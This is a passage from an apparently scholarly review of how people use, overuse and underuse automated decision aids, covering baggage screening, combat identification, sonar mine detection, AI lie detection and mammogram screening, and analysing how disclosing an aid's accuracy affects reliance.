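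In the first experiment, people had a d' of about 2.0 alone and 2.6 with the aid. The aid's own d' was 3, so the best-team formula gives a ceiling of √(2² + 3²) ≈ 3.6. Assuming no bias toward either answer, these values correspond to accuracies of 84% for the person alone, 90% for the person with the aid, 93% for the aid alone and 96% for the best possible team. Participants gained about half of the possible improvement in accuracy, and would have done better by copying the aid.

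The shift in people's criterion shows the cause more directly than their score does. According to the formula for the ideal shift, a person with a d' of 2 should move her criterion about 1.3 toward whichever answer a 93% accurate aid gives, so her criteria after the two answers should be about 2.6 apart. In the three experiments, they were about 1.3 apart. People underrelied on the aid, shifting their criterion only half as far as they should have.

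Bartlett and McCarley tried to improve people's use of the aid by showing the strength of its evidence rather than only its answer, and by awarding and deducting points. Neither made a measurable difference. In *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, Bartlett (2018) then presented the aid's evidence in formats including confidence ratings, likelihood ratios and verbal descriptions, but people remained highly inefficient with all of them.

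Bartlett also used the same task with aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. Participants did better with the 85% and 96% aids than with the 60% aid, but they came closest to the best result possible with a given aid when they used the 60% one. The following table shows why, for a person who is right 84% of the time without an aid. It assumes independent errors and no preference for either answer.

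| Aid's accuracy | Person ignores the aid | Person defers in half of disagreements | Best possible team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 84% | 72% | 85% |
| 85% | 84% | 85% | 93% |
| 96% | 84% | 90% | 98% |

Ignoring the 60% aid lowers the score by one point and ignoring the 96% aid lowers it by 14, so giving every aid the same small weight would produce this pattern. Deferring to the 60% aid half the time would do serious harm. Bartlett's participants were near the optimum with that aid, so they must have deferred to it far less often.

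In baggage screening, people seem to get even less of the benefit a good aid could give. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* reports that people searching for knives with a 93% accurate aid fell much further short of the benchmark than people judging dots had. Part of the difference could come from the benchmark, which assumes that the aid's errors are independent of the person's. That was true in Bartlett and McCarley's task, where the computer generated the aid's errors at random. With real X-ray images, a cluttered bag may cause both the software and the screener to make errors, and even a team that combined their judgments perfectly could then gain less than the formula predicts.

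Liechty (2019), in *The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability*, also had 60 people search images of bags for a knife, showing each image for between a quarter of a second and three seconds. Aids that were right 90% of the time improved detection, but aids that were right 60% of the time did not. At 90% accuracy, an aid that marked a place in the image helped more than one that advised "stop" or "pass", and Liechty suggests that people could check the advice by looking within the marked area. Because a mark is quick to check, a screener can use it well without knowing how often it is right.

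Zhou's subway screeners knew their aid's accuracy. With plain "Danger" and "Safe" messages, their d' exceeded the aid's by about 70% with the 70% aid, 41% with the 80% aid and 11% with the 90% aid. The gain would shrink like this even if people used every aid perfectly. For example, a screener with an unaided d' of 1.67 who combined her judgment perfectly with the aid's would exceed it by 88%, 41% and 19%. The observed gains are not far below those, but Zhou tested nobody without an aid, so 1.67 is just the value that makes the middle figure match. Each group had only six people, and Zhou excluded a participant for being less accurate than the aid, which would make the remaining teams look better.

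In interviews, Zhou's participants with the 70% aid said they felt compelled to check every "safe" image. Those with the 90% aid became more comfortable letting the system hide "safe" images as they saw it perform consistently. Zhou had given both groups an accuracy figure, but the 90% group still wanted to see it confirmed.

Most of these participants were students. CASRA tested airport security screeners, who dismissed about half of one detector's true alarms on bare explosives. Professional experience evidently does not prevent underreliance. But most of that detector's alarms were false, so the screeners had more reason to doubt it than students whose aid was right 93% of the time.

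A common explanation for such doubt is that false alarms damage people's use of an aid more than misses do. In another of Bartlett's experiments, people screened baggage with an aid that was 95% accurate, and false alarms did no more damage than misses. An aid that accurate makes few errors of either kind, which may be why the difference did not appear.

### When the aid gets worse

An aid can become less accurate during use, for example because the weather changes, a sensor becomes noisy or an adversary interferes with it. The user's estimate of its accuracy is then out of date, even if it was correct before.

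Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, reanalyzed an experiment in which 60 people had to report when an aid's reliability had declined. The aid started at 75% or 90% reliability and then, without any alert, either stayed there or lost 5 or 10 percentage points. They counted how many people had reported a decline after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 trials.

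People reported failures more often when the loss was larger and when they had watched longer. When the loss was small or absent, they reported failures less often with the aid that had started at 90%. Tan and colleagues also calculated how large a loss had to be before half the participants reported it. From the middle of the session on, this threshold was higher for the aid that had started at 90%.

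Statistically, a five-point drop in accuracy should be easier to notice from 90% than from 75%, so a good record does not necessarily keep people from noticing a decline. Over 100 trials, the drop raises the expected number of errors from 10 to 15 for the more accurate aid and from 25 to 30 for the other. Chance typically moves the total by about 3 errors in the first case and 4.3 in the second, so five extra errors are easier to distinguish from chance in the first.

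But people may have reacted to the total number of errors rather than to the increase. Suppose someone reports a failure once she has seen 20 errors. In sessions of 100 trials, she will usually report the 75% aid even if it has not changed, and will seldom report a 90% aid that has lost five points. The 75% aid would then get more reports even if people were no better at detecting real losses in its accuracy. The results partly fit this explanation, because reports rose more steeply with the size of the loss when the aid had started at 90%. People with the better aid may have needed more evidence before reporting a failure, which is a difference in criterion rather than sensitivity.

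For someone responsible for a checkpoint, the size of the unreported losses in accuracy matters more than this distinction. If an aid's accuracy falls from 90% to 85%, it makes 50% more errors, but a user would need well over 100 decisions with known outcomes to be reasonably sure of the drop. Whoever runs the system can detect it sooner by testing the aid on bags with known contents.

### Errors that never come to light

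Nearly all the calculations so far assume that the user finds out whether the aid was right. At a checkpoint, she usually doesn't.

The rarity of threats would not by itself stop a screener from learning how accurate an aid is. By the same calculation as before, she needs about 67 to 82 threats with known outcomes to tell an aid that catches 90% of threats from one that catches 80%. If one image in a hundred contains a threat, roughly CASRA's figure for airports, she would have to screen 6,700 to 8,200 images. That would take about 17 to 21 hours at nine seconds per image, the limit in Zhou's experiment.

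A screener has difficulty judging an aid's accuracy because she mostly learns about the threats she finds, and the aid influences which ones she finds. Suppose an aid catches 80% of weapons, and the screener finds 95% of the weapons it flags and 60% of those it misses. In every 100 weapons, she then finds 76 that the aid flagged and 12 that it missed, so the aid seems to have caught 76 of 88, or 86%. If she comes to trust it and hardly looks at unflagged bags, she may find only 10% of the weapons it misses. The aid then seems to have caught 76 of 78, or 97%. The aid seems more accurate as she checks unflagged bags less carefully, and more experience of this kind won't correct that impression.

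Distrust can also prevent learning. A screener who starts clearing flagged bags without a search after a run of false alarms no longer finds out which alarms were real. Her low opinion of the aid then rests on its first few weeks, even if those weeks were unlucky or an engineer has since improved it. Under CASRA's rule of searching every flagged bag when most alarms are false, screeners could also learn how often the alarms are right, if someone recorded the results.

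## Combat identification and mine detection: users told and not told the error rates

An organization that records an aid's errors can tell users how often it is wrong. Defence R&D Canada, the Canadian military's research agency, and its university partners have tested whether this helps by giving the same aid to people who were told its error rates and people who were not.

### When "unknown" may mean a friend

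Modern weapons can hit a target from farther away than a soldier can identify it, so soldiers sometimes fire on their own side. One remedy is an aid that challenges the target electronically. The soldier aims, a device on the rifle sends a laser signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet decodes it and replies. If no reply comes, the aid reports "unknown". Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, point out that an "unknown" target may be an enemy, a neutral party, or a friend whose transponder isn't working. Dust and humidity can also disrupt the signal.

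A soldier should lean further toward shooting after an "unknown" reply when the transponders are more reliable. Suppose she aims at 100 enemies and 100 friends. If a quarter of the friends' transponders fail, she gets 125 "unknown" replies, 80% of them for enemies. If half fail, she gets 150, 67% of them for enemies. Assuming that shooting a friend is as bad as sparing an enemy, the ideal shift in her criterion toward shooting is ln(0.80/0.20)/d' in the first case and ln(0.67/0.33)/d' in the second, which is half as large.

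The share of enemies matters just as much. If one person in ten is an enemy and a quarter of the transponders fail, about seven in ten "unknown" targets are friends, but the soldier sees the same word as in the other two situations.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) gave people an aid like this in a simulated combat task and told half of them how often an "unknown" target was an enemy. A reply of "friend" was always right. The researchers measured reliance through the criterion, which is how much evidence a person needs before shooting. Experimenters who set the share of enemies and the payoffs can calculate what the criterion should be. Someone who shoots more readily than that after an "unknown" is over-relying on the aid, and someone who holds back more is under-relying on it.

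In *Combat Identification (15au)*, the final report on the Canadian project, Bryant (2009) writes that participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability. Telling them its true reliability led them to trust and rely on it appropriately.

This way of measuring reliance assumes that participants weigh the two errors as the experimenters do, but they may not. In pilot studies for a similar simulation, Bryant and Smith found that people were overly cautious because they worried so much about shooting friends. The next participants therefore read that the enemies were planning to attack an orphanage. Such a cautious participant will seem to under-rely on the aid's "unknown" response even if she knows exactly how reliable it is. Comparing her criterion with and without the aid removes much of this problem, since her general reluctance to shoot affects both.

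Wang and colleagues also asked participants what they believed about the aid and how much they trusted it. Those who believed it was reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it, but belief and reliance were not highly correlated. Bryant infers that trust links belief to reliance. Another experiment from the same project makes that doubtful, because changing how people activated the aid and how it presented its answer affected their trust but generally not their reliance.

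### Reliability on the display

Participants who are told an aid's reliability only once may forget it or stop thinking about it, as Dzindolet and colleagues suspected their students at Fort Sill had done. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) instead showed the combat identification aid's reliability on its display, either together with the aid's answer or separately. Some participants saw the reliability as a pie chart and others as a mesh that broke up and dimmed as it fell.

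According to Bryant, people with the mesh were better at telling enemies from friends, and people who saw the aid's reliability and its answer together relied on the aid more appropriately. Both comparisons are between displays, so they show how best to present the reliability figure on screen, but not how much better that is than announcing it beforehand.

Showing people how reliable a machine's advice is does not always help. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) describes a study in which Fletcher and colleagues (2017) showed people simulated sonar returns with rings that indicated how likely each return was to be a target. The rings did not seem to make people any better at distinguishing targets from noise.

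Users can also learn of a flaw without learning how often it causes errors. Bryant and Smith had 24 people guard a position in a simulated village, using a handheld display that showed where friendly soldiers were. When the display lagged by ten seconds, participants shot at more friendly soldiers, whether or not the experimenters had warned them about the lag. They still shot at about as many enemies, and they leaned strongly toward shooting under both conditions.

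This kind of lag makes friends look like enemies. When a friendly soldier walks into view, the display still shows him where he was ten seconds ago, and the spot where he is now looks empty on the display. A user who knows about the lag still can't work out where the soldier is, but she could stop treating an empty spot as evidence of an enemy. The participants apparently didn't do this, or didn't do it enough. Bryant and Smith write that the real systems of the time typically lagged by several minutes.

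### A mine detector with two settings

Navies search for mines using sonar images of the seabed, and software marks any object that looks like a mine. Designers usually set this software to mark objects even on weak evidence, because missing a mine is so dangerous. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when a commander changes that setting with or without telling the operators.

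Seventy students at Dalhousie University looked for mines in sonar images. Half of the images contained a mine, which the researchers had inserted by computer with realistic shadows and noise. Participants clicked on the mine or on a box labeled "NO MINE". They received feedback on their answers only during training, so afterward they could not simply count the aid's errors.

Each participant did two blocks of 50 images alone and two blocks of 100 images with an aid that drew a rectangle around suspected mines. The researchers told everyone that the aid was not entirely perfect and showed them an example of each kind of right and wrong answer. Between the two aided blocks, they changed the aid's criterion but kept its d' at about 2.

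| Aid's results per 100 images | Low false-alarm setting | High false-alarm setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (50 images with a mine) | 39 | 45 |
| Misses | 11 | 5 |
| False alarms (50 images without a mine) | 6 | 12 |
| Correct rejections | 44 | 38 |
| Overall accuracy | 83% | 83% |

Before each aided block, half of the participants heard whether the setting was high or low and what false-alarm rate to expect. According to the script, the aid would raise a false alarm on "24%" or "12%" of "the trials". But these rates applied only to the images without a mine, so false alarms actually occurred on 12% or 6% of all trials.

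Anyone who took the script literally underestimated the aid. With 45 hits and 24 false alarms, 65% of alarms on the high setting would be real, but the true share was 79%. They would also think the high setting made more errors overall, although both settings were equally accurate. The script gave no hit rate, only a statement that the aid might detect "more" or "fewer" mines. As printed, it seems to pair the higher false-alarm rate with "fewer", which is probably a misprint.

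### Criterion and trust

Participants who were not told the false-alarm rate were more willing to report a mine when the aid was set to report mines more readily. Their average criterion, which is lower when people need less evidence, was 1.12 with the low setting and 1.01 with the high one. Participants who were told the rate averaged 1.12 and 1.09, a difference that was not statistically reliable.

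Knocton and colleagues suggest that automation bias caused the shift among users who were not told the error rates. They consider the shift undesirable because both blocks had the same number of mines.

The shift was modest, however. By the counts in the table, the aid's own criterion fell from about 0.20 to −0.29, and the criterion of users not told the error rates fell roughly a fifth as much. Some shift was also correct. On the high setting, an ideal user who is right 84% of the time alone should give each alarm less weight and each silence more, but she also gets more alarms. These effects nearly cancel, and her overall criterion falls by about 0.05. Untold users shifted about twice that much and told users a little over half as much, so neither group was far from the ideal shift.

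A steady criterion also doesn't necessarily mean that participants used the aid well, because people who ignored it completely would show one too. The published averages suggest that both groups rejected a lot of good advice. A criterion near 1.1, combined with an accuracy of 81 or 82%, implies that participants found only about 64% of the mines and almost never reported one that wasn't there. On its high setting, the aid marked 90% of the mines. If these averages can be combined in this way, participants must have either dismissed at least a quarter of the mines the aid marked or clicked in the wrong place.

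Disclosure seems to have had the opposite effect in a study Hollands describes in Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*. Soldiers stood surrounded by screens and looked down a modified rifle at moving targets, some of which had a yellow box around them. They were more likely to identify targets in line with the detector's bias if they knew the bias. They also detected targets much better with the detector than without it, whatever its bias.

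The two results are compatible because "bias" means something different in each. The soldiers' detector was more sensitive to some kinds of people than to others. Suppose it draws a box around 90% of friends and 60% of enemies, and the two are equally common. A target without a box is then an enemy 80% of the time. Soldiers can use this fact only if they know about the bias, and they are then right to use it when identifying targets. Students could not infer from the mine detector's setting how many mines to expect, so they had little reason to change their overall readiness to report one.

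Participants who were told the error rates also trusted the mine detector more than those who weren't, although a difference this large would arise by chance about four times in a hundred if disclosure had no effect. The setting made no measurable difference to trust. The figures could hardly have made the detector look good, especially if participants took the script literally, so perhaps the openness itself reassured them. Du and colleagues describe a similar result from a 2002 study by Dzindolet's group, in which students rated both human and automated aids more favorably after learning how many errors the aids had made.

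Higher trust in an aid is of little use unless people also find more sea mines. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) gives another example of a gap between trust and performance. Feedback meant to calibrate people's trust in an aid did not make their use of it more accurate.

### No gain in finding mines

In the sonar study, neither the aid nor telling participants its error rates measurably improved sensitivity. Without the aid, participants were right on an average of 70% of images in their first block and 84% in their second. With the aid, they averaged 81% at the low setting and 82% at the high one. Sensitivity was significantly worse at the high setting than in the second unaided block.

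A person who is right 84% of the time and leans toward neither answer has a d' of about 2, as did the aid. The best-team formula gives √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83, or 92% correct, but the aid gave only a yes or no, which lowers the maximum to about 90%. Participants therefore scored eight or nine points below what they could have achieved, and slightly below both the aid alone and their own later performance without it. The shortfall is even larger because they were reluctant to report mines, and someone with a high criterion needs a d' well above 2 to get 84% right.

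Overlapping errors would lower this ceiling, but they can't explain a loss, since anyone who is right 84% of the time alone can keep that score by ignoring the aid. Practice might explain the loss, because participants improved by 14 points between their two unaided blocks and had less practice during any aided block they did before the second unaided one. The aided blocks were also twice as long as the unaided ones.

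Knocton and colleagues suspect that participants with the high setting relied on the aid, because it found many mines and they reported less confidence in their own ability than they did in the later unaided block. That explanation fits poorly with the low hit rate implied by the published averages. It seems more likely that a rectangle on about one in four mine-free images drew participants' attention away from the rest of the picture, but the study did not record where they looked.

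Even perfect disclosure might not have closed the gap. Bartlett and McCarley's participants knew their aid's accuracy and still gave its advice about half the weight that accuracy justified. The students in the mine study had less information, and it was harder to use. They also had no practice combining a false-alarm rate with what they saw, which few people could do in their heads. Trained sonar operators might do better because they would recognize more of the aid's errors. Knocton and colleagues note that novices can easily mistake a false alarm for a hit.

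### One image in a hundred

A false-alarm rate doesn't tell an operator how likely it is that the object in the rectangle is a mine. If the aid marks a share *h* of images with mines and a share *f* of images without, and a share *b* of all images contain a mine, then

positive predictive value = bh / [bh + (1 − b)f]

The two settings give these values:

| Images with a mine | Alarms that are real, low setting | Alarms that are real, high setting |
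|---|---|---|
| One in two | 39 of 45 (87%) | 45 of 57 (79%) |
| One in ten | 42% | 29% |
| One in a hundred | 6% | 4% |

In the laboratory, a participant could follow every alarm and usually be right. An operator who did the same on a real seabed, where one image in a hundred shows a mine, would be wrong more than nine times in ten, even with an equally good aid. Both the habits and the predictive value she learned in training would mislead her.

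The base rate also determines what a commander gains by changing the setting. In the experiment, moving from low to high caught six more mines per 100 images but added six false alarms. In 10,000 images with 100 mines, the same change catches 12 more mines and adds 1,188 false alarms, or 99 for each extra mine. The change is still worthwhile if missing a mine is more than 99 times as bad as inspecting a harmless rock, but it would not be if the alarms were so frequent that operators began to ignore them.

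As with a flagged bag, an alarm with a 4% chance of being real is still worth checking if a miss is at least about 26 times as bad as a wasted inspection. Telling operators only that 96% of the alarms are false could easily lead them to check fewer, since CASRA's screeners complied less when a smaller share of the alarms was real. Operators who are given the figure also need an instruction, such as CASRA's rule of searching every bag that triggers an alarm.

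### Which figure to disclose

Du and colleagues compared three kinds of numbers that can be used to tell people how accurate an aid is. Their 60 participants used a drone simulator like the one Schuler and Yang's students used, tracking a circle with a joystick and switching to the photographs when they wanted to check the aid. The aid announced "Danger" or stayed silent. Each participant did 50 trials with an aid that was right 74% of the time and 50 with one that was right 90%, in varying order. Fifteen trials in each set of 50 contained a threat.

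The experimenters told one group the aid's overall accuracy. They told another its predictive values, which are the share of its alarms that were right and the share of times it was right to stay silent. They told a third its hit rate and correct-rejection rate, which are the share of threats for which it sounded an alarm and the share of harmless sets on which it stayed silent. The experimenters made sure everyone could calculate the figures they were given from an example, and kept those figures on the screen throughout.

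| Figure disclosed | Reported a threat without looking | Accepted silence without looking | Total score (out of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *74% aid* | | | |
| Overall accuracy: 74% | 32% | 47% | 10.6 |
| Predictive values: 54% and 92% | 18% | 84% | 11.0 |
| Hit and correct-rejection rates: 87% and 69% | 33% | 38% | 9.9 |
| *90% aid* | | | |
| Overall accuracy: 90% | 58% | 80% | 12.2 |
| Predictive values: 78% and 97% | 48% | 91% | 12.2 |
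| Hit and correct-rejection rates: 93% and 89% | 55% | 60% | 11.4 |

People told the predictive values accepted the aid's advice when it gave no alarm far more often than the others did. Those told the hit and correct-rejection rates had the lowest total scores, while the other two groups scored about the same. The groups did not differ reliably in how often they acted on an alarm without looking, or in how much they said they trusted the aid.

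A natural misreading of the accuracy figures explains much of this pattern. With the 74% aid, 54% of alarms were real, and there was no threat 92% of the time when the aid stayed silent. Users told "87% and 69%" may take the first number as the chance that an alarm is real and the second as the chance that silence means no threat. They would then check the silences, where there is little to find, and trust alarms that are wrong nearly half the time. The overall figure of 74% misleads users in the same direction, but less.

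The extra checking when the aid was silent did not measurably improve detection. All three groups got about 85% of trials right with the weaker aid and 90% with the better one. The people given the predictive values checked mostly after alarms, when the aid was more often wrong. The others spent more time away from the joystick and scored lower on tracking, which accounts for nearly all of the difference in total score.

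Du and colleagues call the predictive values the "gold standard" for behavior. They argue that if 92% of the aid's silences are safe, a person should accept about 92% of them unchecked. But she can't tell which 8% to check. Depending on the points at stake, she may do better to check every silence or none than to match the percentage, as Schuler and Yang's students did. The experiment also had no group without a figure, so it shows which figure works best but not whether any of them works better than giving none. Since participants saw their results after every trial, a group given no figure could have learned a good deal about the aid's accuracy on its own.

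Earlier studies partly agree with this ranking. Du and colleagues describe a study by Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) in which people supervised four drones that labeled targets as enemy or friendly. Those who knew the rate of correct identifications tended to use a more appropriate strategy and performed better. This rate measures only overall accuracy, but that is enough to show which machine needs the most supervision when several differ in quality.

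Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) told participants something close to an automated system's hit rate. Participants had to step in when the system failed to correct an abnormal gauge, and they were told that it caught "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%" of abnormal gauges. They seemed to do no better than people in a previous study who had been told nothing. Comparing people across studies is a weak test, and "slightly above 50%" is vague, so this result should count for less than the direct comparison.

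Du and colleagues advise against presenting hit and correct-rejection rates on their own, but a missed threat in their game lost the player at most five points. When targets are rare and deadly, the percentage of unmarked images that contain no target is the more dangerous figure to present. If one sonar image in a hundred contains a mine, 99.7% of the images the aid leaves unmarked on the low setting contain no mine. An operator who hears this may stop looking at unmarked images. She would then miss 22% of the mines, which she would know if someone had told her the hit rate.

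Error rates are also more practical to establish, because one test is enough as long as the seabed and the mines stay similar. The predictive value changes whenever the ship moves to waters with more or fewer mines, and the new base rate may be unknown. Participants in Du and colleagues' experiment also had to estimate the base rate, which made the hit and correct-rejection rates especially hard to use.

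Plain counts could avoid most of these problems. Du and colleagues cite evidence that people reason more accurately with counts than with percentages, and propose testing counts in this setting. For the low setting, an instructor might say: "In 10,000 images there are about 100 mines. The aid marks 78 of them and misses 22. It also marks 1,188 images with no mine." An operator can then see how many mines she will miss if she trusts the aid when it marks nothing, and how few of its alarms are real. The words "of them" and "with no mine" also prevent the confusion in Knocton and colleagues' script.

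Secrecy may prevent operators from being given such counts. Jamieson told Motherboard that people do not want to reveal how reliable these systems are because the information is sensitive. Knocton and colleagues likewise say that the settings of working mine detectors cannot be released publicly. A navy can share its figures with its own crews while keeping them from an enemy, but outside researchers have to invent the accuracies they test. Jamieson's group has instead asked how reliable an aid would have to be before it helped a soldier at all.

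## Lie detection and mammograms: telling users about good and bad aids

An aid can be so poor that people would do better without it. The military studies of disclosure mostly used fairly good aids, so they hardly tested whether telling users an aid's accuracy protects them from a bad one. Researchers have since tested this in detecting liars on a television game show and cancers in mammograms.

### One honest contestant in three

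On *To Tell the Truth*, an American show of the 1950s, three contestants all claimed to be the same person, such as a mountaineer or a former senator. The real one had to answer the judges' questions truthfully, while the other two could lie. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues gave 545 Americans written transcripts of the show and asked them to pick the real person (*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, 2024). Guessing would be right a third of the time, compared with half the time in a yes-or-no detection task.

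Each participant read five transcripts and answered all of them. They then saw an AI system's answer to each one beside their own, and submitted one of the two. They earned $3 if their final answer on a randomly drawn transcript was correct. The AI was a version of GPT-4 that had picked the real person in 56% of 132 transcripts. The researchers chose each set of five transcripts so that the AI was right on one, two or three of them. Half the participants learned how many it had got right before making their final choices, and the others learned nothing about the AI's quality.

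| Aid's accuracy | Users knew it | First answers right | Switched to the aid's answer | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 30.1% | 21.5% | 25.5% |
| 20% | Yes | 25.5% | 13.6% | 25.1% |
| 40% | No | 39.8% | 24.3% | 37.5% |
| 40% | Yes | 41.8% | 17.1% | 44.0% |
| 60% | No | 37.4% | 24.9% | 47.9% |
| 60% | Yes | 36.2% | 22.9% | 46.2% |

The switching rates are shares of all decisions, including those in which the person and the aid agreed. If their answers were independent, they disagreed about two thirds of the time, so people given no accuracy figure switched in a third of disagreements or slightly more. They switched about equally often with all three aids, which was too often with the 20% aid, since it was less accurate than they were, and not often enough with the 60% aid. Always taking the 60% aid's answer would have made them right 12 percentage points more often.

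Disclosure reduced switching to the advice of the two weaker aids but made no measurable difference with the best one. Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute this to participants' expectations. Participants who weren't told the AI's score guessed, on average, that it had got just under three of the five answers right. Another 181 people, who gave their estimates before seeing any advice and with $1.50 at stake, also expected about three. A score of one or two was therefore lower than people expected, while a score of three was about what they had assumed.

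The researchers conclude that disclosure matters less when an aid is good. However, people with the 60% aid relied on it too little whether or not they knew its accuracy. On average, they were about 60% confident in their first answers, but only 37% of those answers were right. They believed they were as good as the aid, and telling them only the aid's accuracy could not correct that. If they had also known their own accuracy, they would have had reason to switch to the aid's answer in nearly every disagreement. But most of the Fort Sill students who knew both their own total and the aid's still preferred their own answers.

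### Did the figure rescue anyone?

Bhattacharya and colleagues also conclude that disclosing the 20% figure prevented a loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell from 30.1% to 25.5% among people who weren't told the figure and stayed at about 25% among those who were. But both groups finished with about the same accuracy, and the informed group had less to lose because it started lower. Disclosure can't explain that lower start, because the group gave its first answers before hearing anything about the AI. The article reports a gain of 0.4 points for this group, but its table implies a loss of 0.4.

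The informed participants did switch less, even after the analysis accounts for each person having made five decisions, but this could not have helped them much. Suppose a person is right 30% of the time and the aid 20%, independently of each other. In 100 decisions they disagree about 66 times. The person is right in 24 of these cases, the aid in 14, and neither in 28. Each switch therefore loses about 0.15 of a correct answer on average, so by preventing eight switches, disclosure would have saved about one correct answer in a hundred decisions. People who are good at the task gain more from being protected from a bad aid.

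A bad aid can be useful if people know it is bad. Someone who always ruled out the 20% aid's answer and guessed between the other two contestants would be right 40% of the time, well above what either group achieved. The experiment didn't allow this, because participants could submit only their own first answer or the AI's. The effect is stronger when there are only two possible answers. A screener who knew that a weapon detector was wrong 80% of the time could do the opposite of what it advised and be right 80% of the time, so the least useful accuracy in a balanced yes-or-no task is 50%.

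Another weakness of the experiment is that each aid came with its own five transcripts. People scored below chance on the transcripts that the worst aid got wrong, so those were probably harder or more misleading for humans too. This problem affects comparisons between aids, but not comparisons between informed and uninformed users of the same aid.

Bhattacharya and colleagues warn that someone who wanted to spread lies could offer the public a poor lie detector and keep its accuracy secret. Users would think they were checking facts while becoming easier to fool. This assumes that people accept the detector's verdicts, but they may not accept accusations. *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* (Setionago, 2026) describes a study in which people distrusted an AI system more the more certain it was that someone had lied, and so lost some of the benefit of its accuracy. High stated confidence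 can evidently make people rely too little on advice when following it means accusing someone, much as the drone operators were slower to accept advice that led to firing.

### Twelve cancers in 200 mammograms

Like a search for weapons or mines, a search for a tumor in a mammogram has a yes-or-no answer, and targets are rare. Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024) recruited about 640 people online for *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* and did not require medical training. Participants practiced until they were right more than 70% of the time, then judged 200 mammograms. The researchers had copied a cancer from another image into 12 of them.

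Six groups of about 100 people had an aid that drew a red box around suspicious areas. Depending on the group, it correctly boxed 33%, 67% or 83% of the cancers, and half of the groups knew their aid's percentage. A seventh group of 44 had no aid. All the aided groups were told that the box could be in the wrong place or missing.

The aids were accurate on 33%, 66% or 83% of the 12 images with a cancer, and all three performed identically on the 188 healthy images. The Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions*, a summary for general readers, incorrectly gives these percentages as the aids' accuracy across all trials.

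| Stated rate | Cancers boxed correctly | Healthy images with a box | Boxes that marked a cancer | Images without a box that were healthy | Aid right on all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 4 of 12 | 47 of 188 | 4 of 55 (7%) | 141 of 145 (97%) | 72.5% |
| 67% | 8 of 12 | 47 of 188 | 8 of 57 (14%) | 141 of 143 (99%) | 74.5% |
| 83% | 10 of 12 | 47 of 188 | 10 of 58 (17%) | 141 of 142 (99%) | 75.5% |

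The instructions told informed participants, for example, that the box "will highlight the cancer 83% of the time". This is the share of cancers that the box marked in the right place, and it doesn't account for false alarms. As with the hit rates in the drone simulator, participants could easily mistake it for the share of alarms that were real, which was only 17%. Someone told "33%" could also conclude that the aid was worse than a coin toss, although it was right on nearly three quarters of the images.

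Disclosure made performance worse. Informed participants had lower sensitivity and were more willing to report a cancer. They raised more false alarms with the 33% aid (by about a third of a standard deviation) and the 67% aid (by a little under half), but not with the 83% aid. They missed about as many cancers as the uninformed participants. In a clinic, the extra false alarms would mean recalling more healthy women for tests without finding more tumors.

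### Too much trust or too little

Kunar and colleagues suggest in their article that the figures may have made people trust the aid too much or, conversely, that people who learned its accuracy was low may have stopped using it. The Psychonomic Society's summary quotes only the first explanation.

Overtrust fits the results poorly. If the stated rate had made people trust the boxes too much, it should have caused the most extra false alarms at 83%, but it had no effect there.

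The comparison with the unaided group favors the explanation that informed participants underused the aid. Uninformed participants with the 33% aid raised fewer false alarms than people with no aid, and those with the 67% aid seemed to do the same, though less reliably. They may have taken a missing box as a sign that the image was healthy, which would have been sensible because the aid left three quarters of the healthy images unmarked and few unmarked images contained a cancer. Informed participants with the same two aids did not differ measurably from the unaided group. After learning that the aid was poor at finding cancers, they seem to have also stopped using it to clear healthy images, which it did reasonably well.

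That explanation is tentative. The researchers did not ask participants what they thought of the aid, and the unaided group was small enough that the study could have missed a modest difference. They did not preregister their hypotheses. The statistical evidence for the effect was strong with the 67% aid but weak with the 33% aid.

The experiment is still good evidence that an accurate number can make people worse at using an aid. It is weaker evidence against disclosure in general, because the number covered the aid's performance on only 6% of the images. Participants given plain counts for both kinds of image, like those suggested for the mine detector, would at least have known when to believe the aid, though nobody has shown that this would have helped them.

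### "80% correct" or "20% wrong"

Even a complete accuracy figure can be given as either the percentage wrong or the percentage correct. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked 175 Spanish university students to diagnose an invented disease by deciding whether dark or light cells were more common in pictures of tissue. For 60 samples, they saw an AI system's label together with the image. One group read beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third got no figure.

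The AI was wrong on ten of the 60 samples (16.7%), all of which had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. On the last five of these, students who had read "20% wrong" misclassified fewer samples than students who were given no figure. The "80% correct" group did not differ reliably from the group given no figure, and Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasizing the risk of error works better than emphasizing accuracy.

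Their data don't support that conclusion, because the two informed groups did not differ reliably from each other either. The direct comparison gave a p-value of .997, close to the maximum of 1. Only one of the groups differed significantly from the uninformed students, but this can happen even when both figures have nearly the same effect.

Earlier results on wording are mixed. Vicente and Matute describe a 2005 experiment by Lacson and colleagues, in which people looked for a signal letter among other letters and used an aid differently depending on whether they had read "80% correct" or "20% incorrect". They also describe work by Kim and Song, who gave people AI advice on a desert survival problem. Either wording lowered trust and acceptance compared with no figure, and the effects of the two wordings did not differ. Giving a figure seems to matter more than its wording, at least for an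 aid of about this accuracy.

The uninformed students' beliefs are more revealing than the wording. Afterward, they estimated that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time, which was closer to the truth than the estimates from the groups who had read a figure (27% and 35%). They had watched it label samples whose colors they could see for themselves. Yet they followed its errors more often as the task went on. By the end, at least, they knew roughly how often it was wrong, but they had still failed to catch many of its individual mistakes.

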